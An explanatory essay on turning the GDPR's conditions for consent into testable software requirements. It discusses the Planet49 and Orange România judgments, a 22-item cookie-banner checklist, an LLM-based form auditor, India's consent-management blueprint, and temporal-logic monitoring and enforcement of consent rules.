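# Can consent be written as a software specification? Legal consent, checkable requirements and data use by AI systems

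## What does the law mean by consent, and what would it mean to check it?

In data protection law, consent is a person's agreement to the use of information about them. The European Union sets out its rules on consent in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. Most people now give consent by clicking on a web page or in an app, and software records it. Lawyers and computer scientists have therefore tried to rewrite the legal conditions for consent as requirements that someone can test with a program, by inspection or by studying users. If this works for websites, it might also help specify what data an AI system may collect, keep and use.

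Suppose an online shop's sign-up form asks for a name and an e-mail address, and has a box below labelled "Send me offers by e-mail". A customer ticks the box and creates an account, and the shop's database stores a yes. That record doesn't contain the facts that determine whether her click counts as consent. Some of those facts are visible on the page: the box was empty when the page loaded, and the text named the shop. It also matters what the shop later does with the address, whether the customer understood the text, and whether she could have had the account without the offers.

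### The definition and its conditions

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as "any freely given, specific ...". Consent must meet all four conditions. The *data subject* is the person the data describe, here the customer. The shop is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

Consent is freely given when the data subject has a real choice. Under recital 42, consent is not freely given if the person cannot refuse or later withdraw it without detriment. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a regulation's articles and guide how courts read them.) Under recital 43, consent is also doubtful where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, especially between a citizen and a public authority.

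Specific consent is consent to a particular use of the data. A customer who agrees to receive a shop's offers has not agreed to let the shop sell her address to an insurer. If the shop wants to use her data for several purposes, it needs her agreement to all of them.

To give informed consent, a person must know at least who the controller is and what it intends to use the data for. The notice must be in clear and plain language, so accuracy is not enough if no customer can understand it.

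Consent is unambiguous only if the person acts to give it, for example by ticking an empty box, choosing a setting or saying yes aloud. Silence does not count, and neither does leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged.

Article 7 adds four conditions. The controller must be able to demonstrate that the data subject consented. If the request for consent is part of a written declaration that also covers other matters, such as the shop's terms of sale, it must be clearly distinguishable from them. The data subject may withdraw consent at any time, and *withdrawal* must be as easy as giving consent. The controller must tell her about this right before she consents, and whatever the shop lawfully did before she withdrew stays lawful. Finally, anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of tying, which means making a service depend on consent to data use that the service does not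 need.

Under the GDPR, deciding whether consent is free means giving great weight to tying, which is making a contract conditional on consent to data processing that the contract does not need. Recital 43 strengthens this to a presumption that such consent is not free. A flat ban on tying would be simpler to code, but it would change the law.

### When consent is needed at all

Consent is one of six *legal bases* for processing data under Article 6. A controller may also process data that it needs to perform a contract with the person, meet a legal obligation, protect someone's vital interests or carry out a task in the public interest. The shop, for example, needs no box to send a parcel to the address the customer typed in. The sixth basis, *legitimate interest*, applies when the controller or a third party has an interest in the processing that the person's own interests and rights do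 not override. Under recital 47, even direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest, and AI developers often invoke the same basis for training, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

A defective consent box therefore shows only that consent cannot justify the processing. Whether the processing is unlawful depends on whether another legal basis is available, and sometimes none is. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, argue that only consent can justify real-time bidding, the automated auctions in which advertisers evaluate personal data about the viewer before bidding for ad space on a page.

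The ePrivacy Directive also applies to cookies, the small pieces of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Article 5(3) allows a site to store information on a user's device, or to read information already there, only with the user's consent. The exceptions are storage that serves solely to transmit a communication and storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Advertising falls under neither exception (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023, *Automating privacy decisions*). Consent has the same meaning here as in the GDPR, so the same definition applies to the shop's marketing box and the cookie banner.

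These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving cookie consent into the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states' governments dropped this change from the negotiating position they adopted on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick, the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. The present law stands until Parliament and the governments agree on a text.

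### Which sources bind

*Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?* (Santos, Bielova and Matte, 2019) points out that the GDPR's provisions are general on purpose, so that they also cover developments nobody anticipated. Courts and regulators fill in the detail. Legislation and the judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) are binding. Guidance from the national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that keeps their practice consistent, is only persuasive, meaning that a court may follow it but does not have to. The board's main text on consent is its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

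For anyone who writes requirements, the meaning of a failed test depends on this ranking. A pre-ticked box breaks a binding rule. By contrast, Morel and Fischer-Hübner cite a report by a taskforce of the board for the view that a banner without a reject button on its opening screen does not obtain valid consent, and a website owner who disagreed could still try to persuade a court. Santos and colleagues likewise say that a cookie banner must today meet every requirement they derived from binding sources. They only encourage compliance with the others, some of which are based on their own reading of the law.

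### Two judgments

The CJEU's *Planet49* (2019) concerns a form much like the shop's. In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery. The entry form asked for a name and address, with two checkboxes underneath. The marketing box was unticked, but entrants had to tick it to take part. This meant agreeing to advertising by post, telephone, e-mail or text message from sponsors on a list of 57 companies. Entrants could strike companies off one at a time, but if they struck off too few, Planet49 would choose up to 30 sponsors for them. The cookie box, which covered tracking for personalised advertising, was already ticked.

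A German consumer federation sued Planet49. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt found nothing wrong with the pre-ticked cookie box, because users would realise that they could remove the tick. The CJEU disagreed, reasoning that an "indication" of wishes means active behaviour and that leaving a tick in place is passive. It added that when a user has not removed a tick, nobody can establish objectively that she consented, since she may not have read the text or even noticed the box. Entrants had also pressed a button to take part in the lottery, but the CJEU held that this did not indicate a specific wish to accept cookies.

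The German judges had not asked whether Planet49 could make entry depend on agreement to advertising, so the CJEU did not decide whether entrants who ticked the marketing box had freely consented. The validity of their consent remained open, even though they had ticked an initially empty box themselves.

*Orange România SA v ANSPDCP* (CJEU, 2020) was a dispute about proof of consent. In March 2018 the mobile operator Orange România attached copies of customers' identity documents to their contracts. A clause stated that the customer had been informed about the storage of these copies and had consented to it. The Romanian data protection authority fined the company and ordered it to destroy the copies, because it had not shown that the customers' consent was valid. Orange România answered that its sales agents had explained the storage, obtained oral consent and then ticked the consent box.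 Customers who refused could still get a contract, but the contracts did not mention this, and those customers had to sign a special form to record their refusal.

The CJEU held that the controller must prove that the customer consented. A tick made by a sales agent does not prove this, and neither does the customer's signature under the whole contract without some indication that she had read and understood the clause. The court found that requiring an extra form to refuse consent was likely to interfere with free choice, because a company that needs active consent cannot demand an active refusal. For consent to be informed, the customer has to learn what type of data the controller will process, for how long, how and for what purposes, in terms that let her easily work out the consequences of agreeing. The CJEU left the remaining questions of fact to the court in Bucharest.

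If Orange România's account of its sales talks was true, its files would contain the same tick and signature as if the agents had ticked the box without saying anything. Nobody could tell from the files which had happened, and under this judgment the controller has the burden of proving that consent was valid.

### From legal condition to requirement

In software engineering, a *requirement* is a statement of what a system must do or be, precise enough that someone can tell whether the system meets it. A requirement is *checkable* if a stated procedure gives a yes or a no. Under Recital 32 of the GDPR, an electronic request for consent should not unnecessarily disrupt the use of a service, which is too vague to test as written. The member states' negotiating text of October 2026 includes a related rule that is much closer to an engineer's requirement. Rijo reports that a site would have to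 wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again, which a program can check by comparing two dates.

To *verify* a system is to establish that it meets its specification, the full set of its requirements, while to *validate* it is to establish that the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification for the shop's form contains the line "the marketing box is empty when the page loads". A script can verify this by loading the page and reading the state of the box. Validating the line means establishing that an empty box is what the law demands, which the script can't do; someone has to read *Planet49*. The empty box is a *proxy*, a checkable feature tested in place of the legal notion, which here is the customer's free and informed choice.

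Let V stand for "the consent is valid" and R for its proxy, "the box was empty at the start". For consent by tick box, *Planet49* establishes that R is a necessary condition for V, meaning that V cannot hold without it (written V → R). This is equivalent to "not R → not V", so a pre-ticked box proves that the consent is invalid. But R is not a sufficient condition, which would guarantee V (written R → V), because a customer may tick an empty box under a text that misstates what the shop will do with her address.

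Adding requirements narrows the gap between passing the tests and having valid consent. If R₁ to Rₙ are all necessary for valid consent (V), then V → (R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ), and a form that passes every test is free of n known defects. To prove the converse, that passing every test guarantees valid consent, one would have to show that nothing outside the list could invalidate the consent, which no test of the form can do.

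A regulator or researcher looking for violations needs to find only one failed necessary condition, and can check for it automatically on thousands of sites. The controller has a harder task because it must prove that the consent was valid. In the Orange România case, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, read this duty broadly. Santos and colleagues report that, on this reading, the controller must prove that every condition for effective consent was met, not only that the person agreed. A log of clicks is far from enough to prove this.

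Completeness is hardest to show where a term has *open texture*, meaning that its meaning does not settle how it applies to unforeseen cases. "Genuine choice" looks like such a term, unlike "empty when the page loads". Which parts of "valid consent" can be put into checkable form, and how good are the proxies for the rest? Developers may also train AI systems on personal data without anyone having clicked on anything, and AI agents may work inside a person's own mail and accounts. Is the method of any use for such systems?

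## How are the conditions for consent turned into requirements that can be tested?

Santos and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists, broke the legal conditions for consent on cookie banners down into 22 requirements. (The abstract on the journal's page still gives the number as 17.) For each requirement, they noted whether a violation can be detected by having a person look at the banner, by using computer tools, or by studying how users understand it. Their list makes it possible to count how many of the requirements for consent can be checked, at least on a banner.

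### From the legal texts to the list

Santos and colleagues collected legislation, CJEU judgments, the guidance of the European Data Protection Board and its predecessor, and the cookie guidelines of national authorities. Guidelines from eight countries were detailed enough to compare. Italy's authority, by contrast, offered little more than a page of frequently asked questions. The team then sorted the sources by legal force, so that each requirement has a label showing its source.

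Santos and colleagues drew seven high-level requirements from the binding sources. Four are the conditions in the GDPR's definition of consent. The other three are that consent must come before the tracking, that the request must be readable and accessible, and that the user must be able to revoke consent. The word "prior" is not in the definition, so they inferred that requirement, as regulators had before them, from Article 6, which makes processing lawful if the data subject "has given" consent.

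A word like "specific" is still too general to test, because it leaves open how finely a banner must divide its request. A site could ask once for everything, once per purpose, once per cookie, or once per company that receives the data. *Planet49* rules out inferring consent to one thing from agreement to another, and recital 32 calls for consent to every purpose. Under requirement R5, a banner must therefore ask separately for each purpose, and a single request covering several purposes is a violation.

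Santos and colleagues reject any choice finer than one by purpose. Few users know what a cookie is, so choosing among dozens of them would overwhelm people. Nor is a separate choice for each company needed, because the CJEU had held in two cases about public directories that a firm may pass a person's data to another firm for the same purpose without fresh consent. In September 2019 the dictionary site WordReference failed R5 because visitors could switch companies on and off in a list several screens long but could not choose by purpose.

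Prior consent was difficult to turn into testable requirements because the wording of the ePrivacy Directive doesn't match how the web works. It suggests that advertisers access people's browsers to read their cookies, but the browser sends cookies automatically whenever a page loads material from the advertiser. In September 2019, Google's search page stored a cookie called NID in visitors' browsers before they had consented. When the same person later opened W3Schools, a site for web developers, the page loaded a Google search function and the browser sent Google the cookie. W3Schools showed no consent banner. A ban on storing identifiers before consent (R1) would not have caught this transfer, because the cookie was already stored. Santos and colleagues therefore added R2, which forbids sending an identifier before consent. No legal source contains R2, and none of the eight authorities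 mentioned it.

R13, on balanced choice, extends the rule in Article 7 that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Santos and colleagues conclude that refusing must also be as easy as accepting, so a banner with a large bright "accept" button and a faint link for everything else would fail. Several national authorities agree, but the rule in Article 7 covers only withdrawal.

The table lists all 22 requirements. "Guidance" stands for non-binding sources, "own reading" for the team's interpretation of the law, and "technical" for requirements that come from its analysis of how the web works. "In part" means that the test can detect some violations but cannot always determine whether the requirement is met.

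| | Requirement | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No storing of identifiers before consent | Inspector in part, or tool in part | Binding |
| R2 | No sending of identifiers before consent | Tool in part | Technical |
| R3 | No merging of the request into a contract | Inspector, or tool in part | Binding |
| R4 | No tracking wall (access only for those who accept) | Inspector | Guidance |
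| R5 | Separate consent for each purpose | Inspector | Binding |
| R6 | Information page within easy reach | Inspector or tool in part, plus user study | Guidance |
| R7 | Information on the trackers | Inspector, or tool in part | Binding |
| R8 | Information on how to set the banner | Inspector, or tool in part | Guidance |
| R9 | Information on the controller | Inspector, or tool in part | Binding |
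| R10 | Information on the user's rights | Inspector, or tool in part | Binding |
| R11 | Consent only through an affirmative action | Inspector and tool together, in part | Binding |
| R12 | Configurable banner | Inspector, or tool in part | Guidance, own reading |
| R13 | Balance between accepting and refusing | Inspector | Guidance, own reading |
| R14 | No recording of consent before the choice | Tool in part | Guidance, technical |
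| R15 | Match between recorded consent and choice | Inspector and tool together, in part | Guidance, technical |
| R16 | Request distinguishable from other matters | Inspector, or tool in part | Binding |
| R17 | Intelligible request | User study | Binding |
| R18 | Accessible request | User study | Binding |
| R19 | Clear and plain language | User study | Binding |
| R20 | No consent wall (no access until the user chooses) | Inspector, or tool in part | Guidance, own reading |
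| R21 | Possibility to change the choice later | Inspector | Binding |
| R22 | After withdrawal, deletion of the consent cookie and notice to third parties | None from outside | Technical |

Twelve requirements rest on binding law, and three (R4, R6, R8) on guidance alone. For R12, R13 and R20, Santos and colleagues add their own reading of the law to what regulators have written. The remaining four come from the technical analysis, and two of these, R2 and R22, have no legal source. Even the label "binding" did not guarantee agreement at the time, since Spain's authority still accepted continued browsing as consent, which R11 rules out. Some requirements combine binding law with guidance. Under R7, a site must state how long a cookie lasts and who receives the data, which follows from *Planet49*, but the duty to give each identifier's name rests only on guidance.

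### How much a tool can settle

Tools alone cannot fully settle any of the 22 requirements. An inspector can settle twelve. No tool is available for four of these (R4, R5, R13 and R21), and a tool could do part of the work for the other eight. R6 also needs a user study, because one visitor may spot a link at once and another may miss it. R17 to R19 need only user studies. Nobody can completely settle R1, R2, R11, R14 or R15, even with both an inspector and a tool, and nobody outside the companies involved can settle R22. An inspector can settle seven of the twelve binding requirements.

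A basic test of R1 seems easy to automate. The tester opens a page in an empty browser, touches nothing, and checks what the site has stored. On eBay in July 2019, this revealed an advertising cookie called IDE, while the banner announced that anyone using the site accepted cookies. A thorough test is harder because it must also determine whether each stored string identifies a person, and researchers can only guess at this from features such as its length and expiry date. Trackers can also split an identifier between several kinds of browser storage. Finally, the tester must know what the identifier is for, since some purposes need no consent. Neither an expert nor a machine could tell the purpose of one cookie from the description given by the advertising company PubMatic, which said it showed whether "repixeling is in progress".

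Testing R11 requires both a person and software. Banners have no standard design, so a person has to close the banner or scroll down the page. Only software can then check whether the site has recorded consent, and only if it can read the format in which the site stores it. It can do so when the banner follows the Transparency and Consent Framework, a scheme for recording users' choices and passing them on to advertisers. IAB Europe (2026), the industry association that runs the framework, requires participants to follow its policies. For banners outside such a scheme, the tester may be unable to tell what the site recorded.

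Santos and colleagues call their list exhaustive from a legal perspective, but they had already excluded children's consent and the stricter "explicit" consent that the GDPR requires for especially sensitive data. They also did not examine what the purposes stated on a banner meant, and they left out imbalances of power, which depend on the circumstances of each case. An employer's staff website might therefore satisfy all 22 requirements while its employees felt unable to refuse.

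### Letting a language model read the form

Much of an inspector's work is reading, for example to find the controller's name or to notice that one sentence covers two purposes. This is slow, so large audits had to simplify. Santos and colleagues mention one that used keywords to look for privacy policies on 500 leading websites before and after the GDPR took effect, and another that covered the policies of more than 200,000 sites. Matte, Bielova and Santos concentrated their audit on cookie banners that use IAB Europe's framework, where software can read the stored consent. Other researchers examined banner design or tested whether opting out had any effect.

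Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, studied web forms, such as newsletter sign-ups and product demonstration requests. These forms collect names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, and they can be anywhere on a site. The team's tool, Cosmic, uses large language models (AI systems that process text) to read the forms and a small logic program to evaluate them.

Cosmic starts with the site's privacy policy. A language model extracts the purposes for which the site relies on consent rather than another legal basis. Cosmic accepts the legal basis that the policy states, so a company that wrongly claimed a legitimate interest in sending its advertising would probably drop out of the audit at this point.

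An AI agent then searches the site for a form with one of those purposes. It clicks and scrolls for at most 30 steps, saving the code and a screenshot of each page. A model that can process images picks out the form's fields and the text around them, and Cosmic matches these with the code. The surrounding text matters because the sentence that asks for consent may appear outside the form itself.

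In the third step, Cosmic turns the form into a list of facts. Some come straight from the code, for example that an item is a checkbox. Others record a language model's interpretation of a sentence, such as its purpose or the name of the company responsible. In the last step, the logic program compares the facts with nine rules and reports any violation and the form element that caused it.

Li and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and consulted a legal expert. They relied largely on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, and on the GDPR's recitals, so much of their material is persuasive and not binding. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from given ones. Here is rule P₂:

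P₂(R, P, E) ⇐ Purpose(R, P), ElementSent(E, R), Item(E, T, _), IsInSelectType(T)

The arrow means "if", a comma means "and", and an underscore stands for any value. In words: text R asks for consent to purpose P by means of element E if R states the purpose P, E is the element that goes with R, and E is of a type T that users can select, such as a checkbox. Rule P₉ builds on this:

P₉(E) ⇐ (P₁(R, _, E) ; P₂(R, _, E)), Polarity(R), Item(E, _, _)

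The semicolon means "or". P₁ covers requests whose text tells the user what to do, for example to click "subscribe". Polarity(R) holds if R is worded affirmatively, as in "I agree to". So element E satisfies P₉ if it belongs to a request for consent and the user agrees by acting rather than by failing to object.

Li and colleagues give the example of a waiting-list form on the website of the magazine *Good Housekeeping*. The form has a checkbox with the sentence "Please tick this box if you'd rather not receive these emails." The language model identifies a purpose, e-mailing people about the publisher's products. The sentence goes with a checkbox, which users can select, so P₂ holds. But the model classifies the wording as negative, so Polarity(R) is missing from the list of facts. The program therefore cannot derive P₉ and reports opt-out consent. A test for pre-ticked boxes would miss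 this defect if the box started empty, although a visitor who ignored the box would get the e-mails. The form also fails another rule because it doesn't mention that users can withdraw their consent.

A logic program of this kind treats a missing fact as false. Its reasoning is exact, but only about the facts that the language model supplies. If the model overlooks a sentence about withdrawal, the program treats the sentence as absent and cannot detect the mistake. In one case, the model failed to extract a notice that was in small print outside a contact form.

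### What 94.1% counts

Li and colleagues drew their sample from a ranking of popular websites. After they had removed sites without a privacy policy or not in English, 5,823 remained, which they visited through a British internet connection. Cosmic found 3,598 forms that ask for consent and reported 3,384 violations on 94.1% of them. The 3,384 must be the number of forms with at least one violation, because the separate kinds of violation add up to 4,453. (These are the figures in the paper's abstract. The results section gives 3,485 out of 3,599 forms, or 96.8%, but also puts the share of fully compliant forms at 5.9%, which fits the abstract.)

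The most common violation by far was a lack of information about withdrawing consent, which Cosmic reported for 3,223 forms (89.6%). It also found 440 forms with no named controller, 435 that bundled several purposes into one consent, and 286 with no specific purpose. Only 49 forms had pre-selected options, and 20 had opt-out wording.

The headline figure therefore depends on how Li and colleagues formulated a single rule, P₅, which requires the notice about withdrawal to appear with the form. Article 7 requires such a notice before consent but doesn't specify where it must appear. Santos and colleagues place the right to withdraw on an information page that the banner links to. A form with a link to such a page could satisfy their R10 and still fail P₅. Li and colleagues have a reason to be strict, since few people open a privacy policy before they subscribe to a newsletter. Still, an auditor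 who followed R10 might report far fewer violations on the same forms with the same software.

To measure Cosmic's accuracy, Li and colleagues chose 150 forms at random. Two of the researchers independently labelled the forms for seven kinds of violation, and a legal expert checked a third of the labels. The researchers report that, on average over the seven kinds, Cosmic found 98.6% of the labelled violations (the true positive rate) and did not flag 99.1% of the compliant cases (the true negative rate).

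These averages are based on very uneven numbers of violations. Of the 125 violations that the annotators labelled, 99 were missing notices about withdrawal. Three of the seven kinds of violation appeared only once each in the sample, so a detection rate of 100% for one of these kinds means that Cosmic recognised a single form. When violations are rare, many of the reported ones can also be false alarms even if the true negative rate is high. Cosmic reported six forms for not naming the controller, and three of these reports were wrong, mainly because the company was identifiable from a logo or other branding. Two of its nine reports of bundled consent were also wrong, one of them because the model treated a list of topics in the same newsletter as separate purposes. These samples are too small to estimate how many of the 440 and 435 violations of these two kinds reported in the large audit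 are false alarms, but the number may be considerable.

The rates also don't show whether the rules match the law, and a larger sample would not change that. The annotators looked for the same seven kinds of violation as the tool, so the rates measure how well Cosmic reproduces the judgement of people who already accept its categories. If P₅ is stricter than the law, the tool and the annotators make the same mistake, and the accuracy stays at 99%. Testing the rules would take something like a set of forms on which courts or data protection authorities had already ruled. The gap between the rules and the law is especially wide for genuine choice, where Cosmic mostly checks that the form has some control for agreeing, not whether the visitor was under pressure to use it.

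### Where the line between tool and inspector now runs

In 2020 Santos and colleagues assigned R5, separate consent for each purpose, to the inspector alone. They thought a program could check it only if consent banners had a standard design, which they did not. Web forms have no standard design either, but image and language models allow Cosmic to test much the same requirement, by checking that each control serves only one purpose. Software can now also look for the controller's name (R9) and a stated purpose (part of R7) on thousands of sites without relying on fixed keywords. Finding the text has become easier too. In a separate check on 48 usable websites, the agent reached the right form on 45.

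Cosmic handles forms rather than banners, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that software can now do more of the tasks that consist of reading. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for all of these tasks. They attribute the tool's mistakes to the models rather than the logic, so stronger models should make fewer.

Better reading helps less with other requirements. R13 would require comparing how prominent two options are, which none of the nine rules does. Among 51 forms in the sample that mentioned withdrawal, Li and colleagues noticed ten that played it down with small type, faint colours or a position away from the request. All ten counted as compliant. A model that processes images could perhaps learn to judge this, though someone would first have to decide how small is too small. Whether a text is intelligible (R17) still depends on the people who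 read it. R1 remains as hard to test as it was in 2020 where a site conceals the purpose of an identifier, because the page doesn't state that purpose.

Inspectors are still needed even for the tasks that moved to automated tools. Santos and colleagues thought that even the results of a simple keyword search could be used in legal proceedings if a person had verified them. It makes sense to verify Cosmic's results too, because the tool raises false alarms about controllers. Cosmic takes an average of 20 minutes per website, nearly all of it spent on the language models, so it is best suited to listing suspect websites. Li and colleagues wrote to 30 operators about the violations they had found, and one acknowledged the message.

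### Requirements for the system behind the form

Cosmic examines only what a visitor can see. Li and colleagues point out that a site with a faultless form may still ignore the user's choice, lose the record of it or go on using the data after withdrawal. Requirements on these points have to cover the organisation's own systems.

The conditions for consent are made testable partly through a standard format for records. *Privacy technologies* (ISO/IEC TS 27560), an international specification published in 2023, sets out what information a consent record should contain and how to structure it. The organisation keeps one record, and the data subject gets another to keep, called a consent receipt. An earlier standard, ISO/IEC 29184, covered privacy notices and requests for consent, but it dealt with the organisation's obligations and did not provide a record for the data subject to keep.

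A fixed structure lets a program check that a record is complete, and a customer who disagrees with a company about what she accepted can produce her receipt. Neither the record nor the receipt proves that she had a free choice or understood the text, just as Orange România's ticked boxes and signatures did not.

India's data protection Act has the same four conditions for consent as the GDPR's definition, also requires an affirmative action, and adds that consent must be unconditional, according to KPMG's *Decoding the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023* (2023). In June 2025 the Indian electronics ministry went further and released a Business Requirement Document that describes the software itself: consent management systems, the programs organisations use to collect and track consents. JSA's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology releases blueprint for consent management*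 (2025) describes the document as a non-binding technical reference that is not part of the Act. The document also came out before the Act's final rules, which the ministry issued on 13 November 2025, according to EY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 and Rules 2025* (2025).

The Indian document covers consent from collection through validation, update and renewal to withdrawal. The Act sets conditions for consent without explaining how a business should put them into practice. According to Mondaq's *From policy to practice*, the document provides functional steps, interface norms, metadata requirements and audit procedures for each stage. Two of the document's requirements are easy to test. The system must keep tamper-proof logs with specified metadata for every entry, as AZB & Partners (2025) report, and software must verify a user's consent through a live query to the consent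 system, according to Nagar (2025), in *New consent API under DPDP Act set to redefine data use rules*.

Requirements like these make it possible to test some things that an outsider cannot observe. Santos and colleagues found no way to test R22, under which a website must tell third parties when a user withdraws consent. Someone with access to the consent system can at least test the first step by recording a trial consent, withdrawing it and sending a query to see whether the answer is now no. The log should also show the withdrawal and its time. This test does not show whether a company that received the data earlier has stopped using it, or whether another program in the organisation uses the data without sending a query. "Validation" in this scheme means checking whether a consent is on record, not whether it was legally valid when the person gave it.

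The ministry published the document for a competition to build such a system. Bose (2025), in *MeitY selects six firms, including Jio Platforms, for 'Code for Consent' challenge*, reports that six companies reached the coding round. Under MeitY Startup Hub's *Guidelines for Code for Consent*, they demonstrate working prototypes to a jury of academics, officials and industry experts. The winner receives 2.5 million rupees, and the ministry will publish one or more of the solutions for anyone to reuse. The jury scores compliance by how many of the functions defined in the Act a system covers, and also scores ease of use, security and several other qualities. A system can therefore do well on compliance by offering a button for withdrawal and a place to lodge complaints. Whether people agree freely will depend on the organisations that install the system and what they ask customers to accept.

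## What can be proved about a system that handles consent?

A company's internal logs can show when it used a customer's address and whether she had already withdrawn her consent. Visitors to the company's website can't see this information, but a program can check the logs for any use after withdrawal, or stop the company's software before it uses the address. Computer scientists have written parts of the GDPR as logical formulas to give such programs exact instructions. They can then prove that a system obeys a formula, provided that the system reports its actions accurately.

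### Consent before use, as a formula

Consider the policy that a person must have consented before a system uses any of her data. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, write it as follows, here with single letters as variables:

ALWAYS ( FORALL a, d, u, p. uses(a, d, u, p) IMPLIES ONCE ( consent(u, a, p) ) )

The formula describes a log, a list of time-stamped events that the system reports. In it, uses(shop, e-mail, Alice, offers) means that the shop uses Alice's e-mail address to send her offers, and consent(Alice, shop, offers) means that she agrees to the shop using her data for offers. FORALL applies the rule to every combination of application (a), data item (d), user (u) and purpose (p), and ALWAYS applies it at every point in the log. "A IMPLIES B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the rule holds at any point where no application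 uses data. ONCE B is true if B is true now or was true at any earlier point.

The notation is called metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL. "First-order" means that formulas can refer to all individuals, as FORALL does, or to some of them. "Temporal" operators such as ONCE relate different points in time, and "metric" operators can also measure the time between those points, for example to require a reply within 30 days.

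Suppose the shop's log has four lines:

| Line | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | consent(Alice, shop, offers) |
| 2 | Tuesday | uses(shop, e-mail, Alice, offers) |
| 3 | Wednesday | withdraws(Alice, shop, offers) |
| 4 | Thursday | uses(shop, e-mail, Alice, offers) |

The rule applies only to lines 2 and 4, where the shop uses the address. The ONCE condition is met on line 2 because the consent is on line 1. It is also met on line 4, because the withdrawal on line 3 doesn't remove line 1 from the log. The formula therefore allows Thursday's e-mail, although Alice withdrew her consent on Wednesday. A shop that adopted this formula as its whole policy could ignore every withdrawal, but Hublet and colleagues use it only to introduce the notation.

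Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019), in *Monitoring the GDPR*, express the right to withdraw with a different operator, SINCE. In the notation used here, and leaving aside other legal bases, their rule is:

uses(a, d, u, p) IMPLIES ( NOT withdraws(u, a, p) SINCE consent(u, a, p) )

"A SINCE B" holds on line i if B holds on some line j ≤ i and A holds on every line k with j < k ≤ i. Here, the log must contain a consent with no withdrawal after it. The condition holds on line 2 because the consent is on line 1 and line 2 contains no withdrawal. It fails on line 4 because the only consent is still the one on line 1, and line 3 contains a withdrawal. The rule therefore rejects Thursday's e-mail. If Alice agreed again on Friday, the shop could write to her again, because no withdrawal would follow the new consent.

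The rule's protection also depends on which details each event records. In the original version by Arfelt and colleagues, a consent event records the class of data but no purpose, so Alice's consent to receive offers would also let the shop sell her address to an insurer. In the introductory formula with ONCE, a consent event records the purpose but not the data, so consent to offers would cover Alice's birthday as well as her e-mail address.

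The full rule by Arfelt and colleagues also accepts a use, even after consent is withdrawn, if the organisation has ever claimed another legal basis for it. A program can check that the log contains such a claim, but not that a court would accept it. If the shop had logged a legitimate interest in advertising, Thursday's e-mail would pass even if that interest didn't justify sending it.

Arfelt and colleagues tested their rules on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which awards grants to lawyers and architects. The log contained 12,151 events from 587 applications. None were labelled "consent" or "use", so the researchers had to decide which events counted as each. They treated "application received" as consent, because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a consent box, and "review" as a use of the application. A program called MonPoly then found 17 violations almost instantly.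 In seven cases, the foundation received applicants' account numbers before it had approved the grant and had a reason to hold them. Eight withdrawn applications were still in the system. The foundation had not broken the GDPR, because the log ends in 2015, before the GDPR took effect, but the test showed that software can find such faults in ordinary business records.

### Blocking a use before it happens

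MonPoly reports violations. In *runtime enforcement*, a program called an enforcer prevents violations by watching a system as it runs and telling it to block or perform certain actions. (Lawyers use "enforcement" for penalties and orders that usually follow a violation.) Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić sort events by what the enforcer can do about them. An event is *observable* if the system reports it, *suppressable* if the enforcer can block it, and *causable* if the enforcer can trigger it. The shop can make its uses of data suppressable by always asking the enforcer for permission first. It can make deletion causable by giving the enforcer a command that deletes items from the shop's database. Consent and withdrawal are only observable, since they are Alice's own acts.

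A policy is *enforceable* if some enforcer can ensure that the system always complies. This is a weak guarantee, because an enforcer that blocked every use of data would satisfy the consent policy. A policy is *transparently enforceable* if the enforcer needs to step in only when the system would otherwise break the rule. If the enforcer can block uses, the consent policy also meets this stricter standard, because the enforcer can let through every use that follows a consent.

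This method cannot check some duties in the GDPR. For example, an organisation must not keep personal data for longer than its purposes require, which Arfelt and colleagues write as "collect IMPLIES EVENTUALLY delete". No log, however long, can show a violation, because the organisation might still delete the data later. A deadline solves this problem, and the GDPR sets one, normally a month, for deleting data at a person's request.

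Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023), in *Enforcing the GDPR*, built a working enforcer for web applications. Under their rule, a violation occurs when three things are true together:

- the application uses a data item for some purpose
- it collected that item from a particular person
- it has neither that person's consent for the purpose, given and not withdrawn since, nor a logged claim of another legal basis.

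They use the rule's structure to prove that it is enforceable. A violation always consists of a present use of data and certain facts about the past. The enforcer cannot change the past, but it can always prevent the violation by blocking the use.

The second condition corrects an error that *Enforcing the GDPR* identifies in the rules by Arfelt and colleagues. Those rules did not tie a data item to the person it came from, so any user's consent could justify its use. Another error was in the rule for the right to object to processing based on a legitimate interest, which also used SINCE, to require that nobody had objected since the organisation claimed its legal basis. A new consent should restart the check, because only Alice can consent again. But the organisation itself makes the claim of legal basis, so it could cancel her objection by repeating the claim.

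The enforcer also has to identify which data an application is using. This system tags every piece of user input, and anything the application computes from the input inherits the tag. When the application is about to display or send something, the enforcer checks whose data influenced it, then allows or blocks it. The researchers rebuilt a microblog, a conference manager and a health record system in this way. Ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, which was up to ten times as long as in versions without the enforcer but hardly noticeable to a user. Code written specifically for privacy made up less than a tenth of each application. The main obstacle for a company would probably be having to run its software in this special environment, in a programming language that tracks the tags.

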